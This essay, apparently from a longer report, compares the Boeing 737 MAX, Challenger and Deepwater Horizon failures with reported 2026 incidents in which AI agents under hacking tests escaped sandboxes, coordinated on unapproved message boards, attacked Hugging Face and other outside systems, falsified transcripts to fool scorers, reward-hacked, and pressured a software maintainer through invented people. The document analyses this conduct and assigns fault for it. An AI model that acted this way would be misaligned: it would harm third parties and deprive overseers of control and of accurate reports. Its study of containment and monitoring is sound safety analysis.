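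### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX a program called MCAS, which automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the plane was pitched too steeply. MCAS used one sensor at a time, so one faulty sensor could make it push the nose down repeatedly. This happened in both 737 MAX crashes, according to WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures*.

Boeing employees had noticed the danger. In a simulator in 2012, a company test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation of MCAS and judged the outcome catastrophic. In 2015 an engineer emailed colleagues to ask whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor. Yet Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, approved the design without knowing that MCAS relied on a single sensor, according to Roll Call's *House committee* (2020), which reported on the congressional investigation.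 Pilots learned about MCAS only after the first crash.

A Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed 13 minutes after takeoff in October 2018, with 189 people aboard. Staff at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had certified the plane, then estimated that the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if the planes were not fixed. The agency warned pilots and let the planes keep flying while Boeing revised the software. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed with 157 aboard, bringing the deaths to 346, as JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) records. Ignorance explains the second crash much less well than the first, because the FAA had already estimated the risk.

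The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) blamed faulty engineering assumptions, a lack of transparency by Boeing's management and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. Prosecutors pursued only the lack of transparency, charging Boeing with conspiring to deceive the FAA about MCAS. In 2021 the company agreed to pay $2.5 billion to avoid trial. The government later accused Boeing of breaching that agreement, then made a new one, and a judge dismissed the charge in November 2025. A jury had acquitted the only employee to stand trial. In the civil courts, Boeing accepted liability for compensating the families of those killed in the Ethiopian crash.

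### Who knew, and who decided

In all four organizations somebody knew enough to be worried, but in three of them that person did not make the decision. The West Virginia survey stayed in America, the shuttle's senior managers never heard about the teleconference, and Boeing's chief project engineer didn't know a basic fact about the system he approved. At Deepwater Horizon, however, Vidrine saw the reading himself, and an engineer told him it made no sense. Better communication would not have helped much unless the call had also gone to somebody with the authority and inclination to overrule him.

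An organisation can have a formal system for tracking problems and still disregard a warning. NASA kept a list of unresolved problems that included the space shuttle's O-rings until January 23, 1986, five days before the Challenger launch, when the problem was marked closed. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed NASA's booster project, called this an error. Thiokol, the booster manufacturer, had requested the closure. The engineer who wrote the request told the investigating commission that he did so "because I was asked to do it," although Thiokol's engineers were still looking for a solution.

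Close calls can also reassure people when they should alarm them. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, compared NASA's reasoning to Russian roulette, in which each survival makes the next pull of the trigger seem safer. Before Challenger the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. If the true risk of disaster had been 1 in 25 per flight, the chance of such a record would still have been

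(24/25)²⁴ ≈ 0.38

or better than one in three. The flights that came back with burned seals told NASA far more about the risk than the fact that they came back.

Schedules and costs mattered too, though more in some disasters than in others. Boeing was rushing to compete with the Airbus A320neo, and its managers put up countdown clocks to remind staff of deadlines. Mulloy admitted complaining that the new temperature limit might delay the launch until April. But Jerry Mason, the Thiokol executive who called for a management decision, testified that such remarks made little difference to him. At Macondo, repeating the test would have taken little time, so haste explains Vidrine's last choice less well than it explains some of BP's earlier ones.

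Regulators did little to counter any of this. NASA had no outside safety regulator for the shuttle. FAA managers overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request, according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020). The offshore regulator did not require the negative pressure test, and neither BP nor Transocean had a written procedure for interpreting it or formally trained staff to run it, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Several immediate causes contributed to Macondo blowout*. This complicates Barbier's account, in which two men misread an easy test. Every expert at the trial agreed on what a failed test looks like, but BP had not made sure that the people on the rig would apply the same standard. William Reilly, who co-chaired the presidential commission on the spill, reluctantly concluded that the whole industry had a problem, according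 to the University of Alaska Anchorage's *Oil Spill Commission cites avoidable 'management failure' as Macondo blowout cause* (2011).

### The normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the Challenger disaster because it looked like misconduct. In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she recalled that the commission seemed to have exposed "amoral, calculating managers" who knew about the flaw and broke the rules to keep flying. The original records changed her mind. For example, commissioners had taken NASA's "waivers" to mean that managers were casually setting requirements aside, but a waiver was a formal procedure. Much of what she had taken for rule-breaking fully complied with NASA's rules, according to an extract in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. She also rejected Feynman's comparison with Russian roulette,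 because engineers had analyzed the damage before each decision to fly.

*NASA Revisited* (Vaughan, 2006) describes how NASA accepted one anomaly, then more and more, until flying with damaged O-rings became routine. Vaughan called this pattern the *normalization of deviance*. When a flight returned with a damaged seal, engineers would study it, and managers would formally accept the risk and fly again. The next time, they compared the damage with what they had already accepted instead of with the original design, in which hot gas was never to touch the seals.

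In 1984 NASA permitted some damage to the seals because it calculated that gas could eat away at most 0.090 inches of one, and a seal missing 0.095 inches had held in a test. That left a margin of about 5%. The margin looked wider after a seal missing 0.125 inches also held in a later test. In April 1985 a seal in the nozzle joint lost 0.171 inches, well beyond any prediction. Reviewers blamed the leak-check procedure, proposed changing it, and cleared the next flight.

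If Vaughan is right, most of NASA's managers were closer to negligence than to recklessness, because they sincerely believed the risk was acceptable. That belief would not excuse them under an objective standard, just as good faith did not excuse Menlove for his haystack. But it does affect the remedy, because punishing rule-breakers accomplishes little when people are following rules that have gradually become lax.

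Charles Perrow, the sociologist who called some accidents "normal", objected that Vaughan had blamed culture for what was really a use of power, in which managers with a schedule to keep overrode engineers who knew better. Both accounts fit part of the record. Vaughan explains well how burned seals became acceptable over the years before the launch. The engineers had not come to accept the cold in the same way, however. On the final night they said it was outside their experience, and people with more authority overruled them.

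NASA repeated the pattern with Columbia, even though Challenger had by then become one of the most thoroughly studied accidents in history. Insulating foam struck the shuttle on every mission, and managers came to treat it as a maintenance problem. In 2003 a large piece broke off and damaged Columbia's wing. Managers turned down engineers' request for satellite images of the damage, and seven more astronauts died when the shuttle broke up on its return.

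### Are some accidents inevitable?

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow argued that certain technologies will eventually fail however well people run them. He was writing after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, where misleading instruments led operators to cut back the reactor's cooling water. The technologies he described have *complex interactions*, meaning that their parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot readily see. They also have *tight coupling*, meaning that one failure quickly leads to the next, with no slack to recover. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a problem in one department rarely destroys another. Dams are tightly coupled, but their parts interact in fairly simple ways.

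Systems that are both complex and tightly coupled need contradictory kinds of management. Operators facing a surprising combination of faults need freedom to investigate and improvise, but tight coupling requires central control and drilled responses. Adding safeguards may not help, because every safeguard is another part that can interact with the rest. Perrow concluded that society should abandon nuclear power.

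Charles Perrow argued that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems, but he blamed Bhopal and Challenger on managers who had not tried hard enough. Deepwater Horizon and the 737 MAX look similar. Each of the four disasters had a known precaution that required no breakthrough: keeping the tank cold at Bhopal, waiting for a warmer day to launch Challenger, repeating a pressure test on Deepwater Horizon, and using a second sensor on the 737 MAX.

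Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, studied organizations that ran dangerous technology with very few accidents, which they called *high-reliability organizations*. On US aircraft carriers, jets land within a minute or so of each other on a crowded, moving deck, yet crews seldom have serious accidents. The researchers credited constant training, overlapping checks and an unusual attitude to authority. Even junior sailors can stop a landing if they see a hazard, and in one well-known case a sailor received a commendation for admitting to losing a tool on deck, even though this halted flying.

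Scott Sagan, a political scientist, tested the two theories on the US nuclear arsenal in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He expected its record to favor the optimists, since no weapon had ever gone off by accident, but in the archives he found a long series of close calls. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard in Minnesota shot at an intruder climbing a fence, probably a bear, and raised the alarm. Faulty wiring at a base in Wisconsin turned the alarm into the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them. In 1968 a bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule, in Greenland. It had been circling as a backup way to check that the radar station there was still intact, and a crash onto the station could have looked like the start of a Soviet attack. The extra safeguard had created a new danger, as Perrow's theory predicts.

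Sagan also found that military units hid their errors or explained them away, which kept others from learning from them. Because none of the close calls led to a nuclear explosion, the record alone is not enough to tell skill from luck, although a defender of high-reliability theory can argue that something must have worked.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks both camps confuse reliability with safety. In a 2009 paper, she and her colleagues pointed to the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. The most likely explanation is that the legs shook as they unfolded, and the software registered the vibration as a touchdown and shut off the engines while the craft was still in the air. Every part did what its designers had specified. MCAS also worked as Boeing had designed it to when it received a false reading. Leveson thinks Perrow is too pessimistic, because engineers can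 often redesign a system to be simpler and more loosely coupled. She also doubts that carriers prove much about other industries, because their technology is well understood and a captain can stop flying in peacetime. She proposes treating safety as a problem of control, by working out what must never happen and checking that someone or something can prevent it.

Leveson thinks fewer accidents are inevitable than Perrow supposed, but that more vigilance by operators won't prevent the avoidable ones. Much of the carelessness that matters happens years earlier, during design.

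### Judging with hindsight

All these precautions look obvious now. Knowing how events turned out makes the outcome seem more predictable than it was, an effect psychologists call *hindsight bias*. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in 1975 by having people read about an obscure war between British forces and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Those who had been told an outcome rated it as more likely than others did, even when they tried to answer as if they didn't know it.

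Hindsight bias affects judgments of negligence. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski (1995) told participants about a city that had to decide whether to pay for a precaution against flooding. Of those who considered the choice in advance, 24% thought the precaution was worthwhile. Of those who learned that a flood had followed, 57% thought the city was negligent for not taking it. Warning people about hindsight made no significant difference. Experts show a related effect. In a 1991 study by Robert Caplan and colleagues, anesthesiologists reviewed identical cases in which only the severity of the injury varied, and ratings of "appropriate care" fell by 31 percentage points when the injury was permanent instead of temporary. However, a 2004 review of 95 studies by Rebecca Guilbault and colleagues found that hindsight bias was, on average, small to moderate. A bias of that size can change the judgment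 in a close case, but it would not make exemplary care look like gross negligence.

The best protection is evidence from before the disaster. By that standard, the finding against BP is strong, because Hafle objected to the readings while there was still time to act. Challenger is a harder case. That evening the managers compared only the flights with damaged seals, which had occurred at both warm and cool temperatures, and they saw no pattern. The commission later included the undamaged flights. Seals had suffered damage on only 3 of the 20 flights at 66°F or above, but on all 4 of the flights at 63°F or below. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be

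7/24 × 6/23 × 5/22 × 4/21 ≈ 0.0033

or about 1 in 300. Somebody who already suspects the cold will find that comparison easy to think of, which is a reason for caution. But Boisjoly did suspect the cold, and had been asking for better data since October. NASA and Thiokol already had the flight records and could have done this analysis in an afternoon.

The choice of cases creates another bias. Investigators spend years on organisations that suffer disasters, but almost nobody audits those that ignored similar warnings and were lucky. Most large companies have deadlines, worried engineers and a backlog of unresolved faults. The four inquiries therefore show how carelessness can lead to disaster, but they cannot show how often it does, or what share of all disasters it causes.

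### How far the comparison extends to AI

AI developers resemble these organizations most in their management. They compete to release products, run many of their own safety tests, and know far more about their systems than any regulator does. They also have to interpret close calls, including the agent escapes of 2026. A company that relaxed its limits each time a model misbehaved without doing harm would be repeating the mistake NASA made in its O-ring reviews, even if it made each decision after careful analysis.

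AI developers most obviously lack long experience. Aircraft designers can draw on decades of crash investigations, and aircraft carrier crews rehearse much the same operations for years. An AI developer may replace its main model within months, so its staff have less time to learn how it fails. The experts at the Deepwater Horizon trial agreed on what counts as a failed pressure test, but there is no similar agreement on which test results show that a model is too dangerous to run. This makes negligence harder to prove in borderline cases. It also gives developers more reason to leave a wide safety margin, since nobody yet knows how much is enough.

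An AI agent is also a different kind of hazard from an O-ring or an oil well, because it can search a sandbox for flaws and try one after another in pursuit of a goal. An engineer might reasonably ignore a weakness that chance events would expose once in a million runs, but a capable agent may find it on the first. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. Reasonable care in AI therefore has to draw on security, where people plan for an opponent, as well as on industrial safety.

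In other respects, AI developers have the easier task. They can record everything an agent does, loosen the coupling by making it wait for approval before risky steps, and shut down a model that runs only on their own servers. Thiokol's engineers had two dozen flights to learn from and could not launch a shuttle in freezing weather as a test. An AI developer can often repeat a test thousands of times before a release, so it will usually have less excuse for not knowing about a danger.

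## Were the AI agent escapes of 2026 the fault of developers or of models?

In the summer of 2026, three AI companies and a British government institute disclosed that AI agents had attacked outside organizations during tests of the agents' hacking ability. The testers had not asked for those attacks. The incidents were near misses, with little known damage, but they are the best evidence so far on how much of the danger comes from careless developers and how much from badly behaved models. The companies have published a good deal about what their staff knew and when, along with parts of the models' *chain of thought*, the notes a model writes as it works.

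### The warnings at OpenAI

The breach of Hugging Face began when OpenAI tested its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to exploit a particular software flaw and retrieve a hidden string of characters. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, without internet access. It left out some of the safeguards in its customers' versions so that it could measure the most its models could do. An unreleased research model was responsible for most of what followed.

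The trouble began earlier, in training. On May 8 an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it could not open. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible, and the agent tried at length to get online but failed. Over the next few days other agents began leaving one another notes on a shared service inside OpenAI's research network. The notes grew into a message board that nobody at the company had approved. OpenAI's technical report, published on August 26, gives the dates of later events.

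| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What OpenAI knew and did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training reached the internet without permission | One internal team saw message board activity and some of the forbidden internet access |
| June 26–27 | Agents in an ExploitGym run took administrator control of the shared service | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to the run. On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
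| July 4–6 | Heavy agent activity knocked the service out | Responders discovered the takeover, shut the service down and blocked the flaw behind it |
| July 7 | | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests |
| July 8–13 | Agents got past the isolation again, set up a new message board and broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not detect the intrusion |
| July 16–17 | Agents were attacking OpenAI's own research network | Hugging Face announced a break-in. OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask whether any OpenAI data was affected |
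| July 19 | Agents gained administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | A security alert led OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests |
| July 20–21 | | OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in, told Hugging Face and then told the public |

At Hugging Face the agents ran their own commands on dozens of servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

The advice of June 27 is the hardest of these decisions to defend. By then the responders had worked out that agents in the test were using an internal service as a message board and to move through the network. Yet OpenAI says that on July 5 the leaders handling the outage did not realize that the message board existed or what it meant. Information had stopped partway up the organization, as it did before the Challenger launch. But the people on call in June had the information and gave the advice themselves, so their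 position is closer to that of BP's supervisor on the Deepwater Horizon.

The restart on July 7 is easier to understand. OpenAI had found a break-in and fixed the flaw that allowed it. But it had treated the event as a software fault, and had not yet worked out what the break-in implied about the agents attacking the software. The next day, the agents got past the isolation again by a different route.

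Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI's blog post *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but the technical report published the same day says "could have". Only "should" implies that the company failed to meet a standard, since "could" means just that an earlier response was possible.

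Both versions add "with the benefit of hindsight". Hindsight probably makes the May sighting look clearer than it was, since one team had noticed a few odd events among a great many training tasks. Hindsight is a weaker excuse for June, when a security tool had raised an alert and staff had correctly identified the cause.

OpenAI's best defense is that the breach was, by its account, the first known case of AI agents mounting an unauthorized attack as a group. Its on-call staff also apparently had no clear rule about when to stop a run because agents were misbehaving. These points excuse the staff more than the company, which was running the test to find out how well its models could hack.

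### What the models contributed

OpenAI had sometimes rewarded its agents for cheating, though it had not told them to cheat. When it reviewed the training of the research model, it found that agents probed their surroundings and cheated more as training went on. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It got access to the original, copied it and earned a high reward, which made similar behavior more likely. Another had to give a social media post a particular timestamp, but its tools couldn't set one. It took control of its computer, changed the time and also earned a reward.

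Developers want agents that do not give up easily, and these agents hardly ever gave up. On 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, no OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the breach. Comparing the two groups task by task gives

(0.93/198) ÷ (0.07/700) ≈ 47

so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join the board. The creators of ExploitGym say that some of its tasks may be impossible, because it is not always easy to tell whether a flaw can be exploited. The persistence was a trait of the models, then, but the testers had given them something hopeless to persist at.

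The agents also influenced one another. Two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents did. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used the main message board between July 8 and July 13 and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them, a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, took part in the attack on Hugging Face. But of the 533 that had been on the board for some hours when the attack started, more than 90% quickly joined.

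The agents divided up the work. One acted as a coordinator and sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Others agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own results, because the rest of the group would learn something.

OpenAI's first disclosure described agents looking for answers to the test, but METR found that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct answer to any task. They hesitated to use these answers because they believed that the scorer would also check how they had got them. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the agents could have passed without the attack by handing in their correct answers.

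Many of the agents recognized that they were overstepping. One noted that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and took part anyway. Another wrote that it should not harm real systems without permission, then dropped the objection when a fellow agent posted "GO". A few refused, including one that wrote "We won't" after calling what it saw on the board "clearly unethical".

None of this looks like malice in the narrow sense. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the breach, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). The behavior closest to scheming was that some agents learned to falsify transcripts, making them show one command while the computer ran another. METR found signs of this in about 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it had. In the cases METR examined, the agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer, not people,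 although the same trick could mislead a person who read the transcript.

METR's evidence is limited because OpenAI defined the period under investigation and could remove confidential details, and because the investigators had to rely heavily on AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable", to get through the enormous transcripts. The agreed scope also excluded OpenAI's safeguards and its response to the warnings, which matters more for judging fault. METR therefore does not try to clear the company of carelessness, and could not do so from this investigation.

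### Tests with the internet open

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, reports that in six of them Claude, Anthropic's model, had broken into the real systems of three organizations. Claude's prompts described a simulation with no internet access. However, a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, a contractor that supplied the test environments, had left the internet open, so Claude did not have to escape from anything. Neither company noticed, and the two victims that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed either.

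Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500, but this rate is a poor guide to how Claude behaves once it has found a real target. The total covers every run in which Claude might have got online, and most of those runs may never have led it to a real target.

The three models involved behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It recognized that the company was real but continued, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package in a public registry, and 15 outside systems installed it. Early in the run it had noted that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then convinced itself that the internet it could see was fake. An unreleased research model broke into a third company's application and stopped on its own when it realized the target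 was real.

Anthropic has changed its explanation of these incidents. In July it judged them "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to an alignment failure (a harness is the software that runs a model during a test). A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it blamed both its operational security and its models, and admitted that it had largely relied on a single layer of defense.

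By September Anthropic had found a fourth incident, from January, which its first review had missed. It found nothing else as serious in a wider search of about 481 million transcripts. It also withdrew its earlier explanation that Claude had mistaken the real targets it attacked for simulated ones. It now attributes the attacks partly to *biased reasoning*, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way allows it to continue, and partly to "recklessness", which it uses more loosely than the law does to mean a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task.

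This revision rests on experiments with Mythos 5. Researchers showed other copies of the model the results it had received during the incident, one at a time and without the surrounding context. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly said so in only about 1% of its actions. The researchers then replayed the run from just before the model committed to publishing the package, and added stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that it might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead with actions outside the sandbox stayed at about 45%. The model abandoned its original plan only when told outright that it had reached the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to carry out the plan in 22% of replays.

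Such replays are artificial, and AI graders scored them, but the results suggest that a wrong sentence in the prompt doesn't explain everything Mythos 5 did.

In August, Meta confirmed to Fortune (2026) that one of its models had exploited a flaw in an outside service after Irregular mistakenly gave the model internet access. CTV News reported that Irregular called this the "exact same" problem that Anthropic had disclosed. One contractor's error had thus exposed outsiders to the models of two competing companies.

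The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave its agents internet access so they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations. In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI noticed on July 28, when a general security monitor flagged unusual traffic, and ended all the runs within an hour.

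AISI accepts part of the blame. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it had to go out of bounds to finish the task. In other runs, the agent went out of bounds even though it had everything it needed.

The Anthropic and Meta cases were misconfigurations, because their contractor left internet access on by mistake. AISI chose to leave it on, so its case was not a misconfiguration. Misconfiguration explains only part of what happened at OpenAI, where agents found previously unknown flaws. Some summaries nonetheless attribute all of these cases to misconfiguration.

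### Rival explanations

Klonick argued on July 29, four weeks before OpenAI and METR published their reports, that someone had left the door open. The article quoted security engineers who blamed OpenAI. Dan Guido, of the security firm Trail of Bits, called the breach "a containment failure with the safeties turned off", and Jake Williams of IANS Research called it a massive control failure. Klonick also distrusted how OpenAI told the story. In Klonick's view, a company that says its models were so capable that they fought their way out is advertising as well as apologizing, and is steering legislators toward off switches for rogue machines and away from ordinary rules for careless firms.

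Later reports weaken part of this argument. Klonick wrote that OpenAI had "misconfigured its own containment", but OpenAI now says that it had tested the sandbox and that the agents combined several unknown flaws to get past it. OpenAI has an obvious interest in saying so. It did have the security company CrowdStrike check its key findings, though METR did not try to confirm its report. However, the reports also gave Klonick's side much stronger evidence than a guess about the sandbox, by showing that staff had looked into the agents' behavior two weeks before the break-in and let the run continue.

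Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, sees the breach mainly as a warning about the models. Writing in a personal capacity, Cotra compared it with the reward hacks developers had reported six months earlier, in which a single agent might edit a test to make it pass. In July, more than a thousand agents cooperated for days on ambitious ways to cheat. Cotra thinks this was more than halfway from those earlier hacks to a full AI takeover, and that within another six months agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation going inside an AI company.

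That is a personal impression, and it extrapolates from one jump. The July agents were also careless about secrecy, writing openly about cheating in notes that OpenAI could read. But Cotra's concern does not depend on whether OpenAI was negligent. If models are becoming more cooperative, more persistent and better at finding flaws, developers will need to take more care next year than was adequate last year.

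OpenAI attributes the breach, which it calls a "warning shot", partly to faults in its models and partly to its own failure to extend safeguards to internal tests and its slow response to early signs. Its technical report also describes a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", which is harder to accept. More than a fifth of the test consisted of tasks that no model had solved, the company wanted its agents to persist for a long time, and agents had been using message boards since May. These conditions all existed before July 8, and OpenAI could have known about them.

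### Would a sound sandbox have been enough?

One way to compare these explanations is to ask what the same model would have done in a better environment. Anthropic believes that none of its incidents would have happened if internet access had been off, as the company intended, and the same is presumably true of Meta's. At AISI, limiting which sites the agents could reach would probably have prevented most of the harm.

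OpenAI's case depends on whether its sandbox was "sound", which should mean as good as one a careful company could have built from what people knew in June, not flawless. OpenAI's engineers repaired the sandbox in early July, and the agents got past it again within about a day of the restart. This is the strongest evidence in any of the cases that ordinary competence at containment may no longer be enough.

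One reply is that the tests should have run on machines with no connection to the outside. OpenAI explains that some research needed downloads or web pages, and that its controls balanced usefulness against security "based on OpenAI's understanding of the threat at the time". That may justify allowing a connection for a model that edits spreadsheets, but it is a poor reason to keep one for a hacking test after agents had already used the internet without permission in May.

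Taking care also means monitoring models as well as containing them. OpenAI already had monitors that read models' chains of thought, and it used them on many training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not on these tests. It estimates that its present monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate is somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying this incident. Even so, OpenAI removed safeguards because a filter that blocks hacking would spoil a test of hacking ability, and that reason does not apply to a monitor that only watches and alerts a human.

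If OpenAI had used its monitors, or stopped the run on June 27 and found out what its agents were doing, the break-in at Hugging Face would probably not have happened that July. The agents might still have gained internet access for a while.

### Would a better-behaved model have been enough?

The opposite comparison keeps the flawed environment and changes the model. AISI's exercise comes close to a natural experiment of this kind, because it put seven models through similar tests with the same open internet. Mythos 5 overstepped in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the OpenAI models involved in the Hugging Face breach, overstepped in 1 of 35, and the other five models in none of their 44. The runs were not fully independent, since some agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. A weaker model may also stay within bounds only because it lacks the skill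 to leave them. But GPT-5.6 Sol is not a weak model, so the gap between it and Mythos 5 suggests that a model's character matters.

Anthropic found a similar gap when it rebuilt the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The research model that stopped by itself in the real incident usually kept attacking when Anthropic replayed its run.

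A 30% rate is far too high to rely on, and a much lower one might be too. Suppose that only one agent in 10,000 would ever attack an outsider. In a test with 30,000 agents, the chance that at least one of them would do so is

1 − (9,999/10,000)³⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

The numbers are invented, but OpenAI did launch tens of thousands of agents, and in July the first few attackers recruited hundreds more through the message board. Good behavior can therefore make a flawed sandbox much safer, but a company testing at this scale would need models that almost never misbehave.

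How well a model behaves also depends on what its testers tell it. After the breach, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. Adding the instructions and supporting software that customers' versions use could cut the rate to less than a hundredth of that in the test setup. Anthropic's prompts had never stated which systems were in bounds. When its researchers inserted a reminder at the end of the Mythos 5 transcript, the model stopped at once 90% of the time, but when they inserted it three turns earlier, the model stopped only 40% of the time. A sentence about scope would not have been a reliable safeguard, but it would have taken almost no effort to add.

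### Who is responsible for how a model behaves?

In most of these cases, either better precautions or a better-behaved model would probably have prevented the harm, but the precautions would have been much easier. Anthropic and its contractor could have checked whether the internet was off before the tests began. OpenAI could have stopped a run that its own security staff had already traced. Nobody yet knows how to train a capable agent that can be trusted never to overstep. For the incidents of 2026, this supports the weak thesis that reasonable care would have prevented the harm, and gives some support to the strong one. That support would shrink if agents kept getting past repaired sandboxes as quickly as they did in July.

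Developers also made the models, and a model's disposition to cheat comes at least partly from training. To test this, Anthropic trained a model on 80 of its own training environments in which models could cheat or had cheated. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked outside systems to complete its tasks. Anthropic's released models did not misbehave to the same degree. So when an agent breaks into another company's servers to cheat on a task, part of the cause may be that its developer did not check carefully enough what it was rewarding in training months earlier.

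Anthropic's record shows how such a lapse can happen at a company trying to avoid it. By the spring of 2026 it was producing new training environments faster than it could vet them. In April it froze all changes for about a month, and it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use as faulty. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed the automatic warnings as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in training longer.

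Bad behavior by a model is not always evidence of careless training. Anthropic looked for the origin of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and found no single root cause. The problem did not become more common during training, and the company's checks before release had not revealed how serious it was. A developer that ignored a warning about its sandbox failed by a standard any security team would recognize, but there is no standard yet for how thoroughly a developer should search a model for previously unseen flaws.

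## How much of the danger comes from malice, scheming models or competition instead?

In the agent escapes of 2026, testers left gaps and models exploited them, but nobody wanted to hurt anyone. A much larger disaster might begin differently. Four rival accounts give different main causes: people who use AI to do harm, models that hide their aims, competition between developers, and a technology that nobody yet knows how to build safely.

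### Counting risks

Counting the known risks that fall under each of these accounts would be the simplest way to compare them. The MIT AI Risk Repository, a database that Peter Slattery and colleagues launched in 2024, gathers risks from published lists and sorts them by cause. Its first edition held 777 risks from 43 documents. Slattery and colleagues classed 37% of them as unintentional and 35% as intentional, and the source documents did not specify intent for the rest. By December 2025 the database had more than 1,700 entries.

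The near tie in that first edition is no evidence about which kind of harm is more likely. An author who lists phishing, blackmail and forged videos separately adds three intentional risks, while "loss of control" counts as a single entry even though it could matter far more. Popular worries also appear many times because many documents repeat them. Similarly, a list of causes of death could accurately include one line for heart disease and one for lightning without showing which kills more people.

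The labels also fit negligence badly. "Unintentional" covers blameless accidents as well as careless ones, while "intentional" includes both harm an AI system causes in pursuit of a goal and crimes that a careless developer made easy.

### Criminals with capable models

Plenty of people already want to rob banks or black out an enemy's cities, and many lack only the skill. In April 2026 a model became the first to complete a simulated attack that AISI, the British testing institute, had built around a small, weakly defended company network. AISI has since built Zero Energy, a much harder network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, without human help.

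Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, but typically needed 42.6 hours and $429. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had spent five months on the network, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected it to remain unbeaten for much longer.

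The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The model succeeded in all twelve attempts, but its true success rate could still be about 78%, since 0.78¹² ≈ 0.05. Even if one attempt in five failed, a criminal could afford to keep trying at $168 per attempt.

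AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards. This matters most for the negligence account, because a criminal using the public version would first have to get past them. OpenAI puts a model in its "Critical" category if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. While still assessing Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that level and had scaled up its testing of safeguards to match. So even when a person intends harm, the developer usually has a chance to stop the crime.

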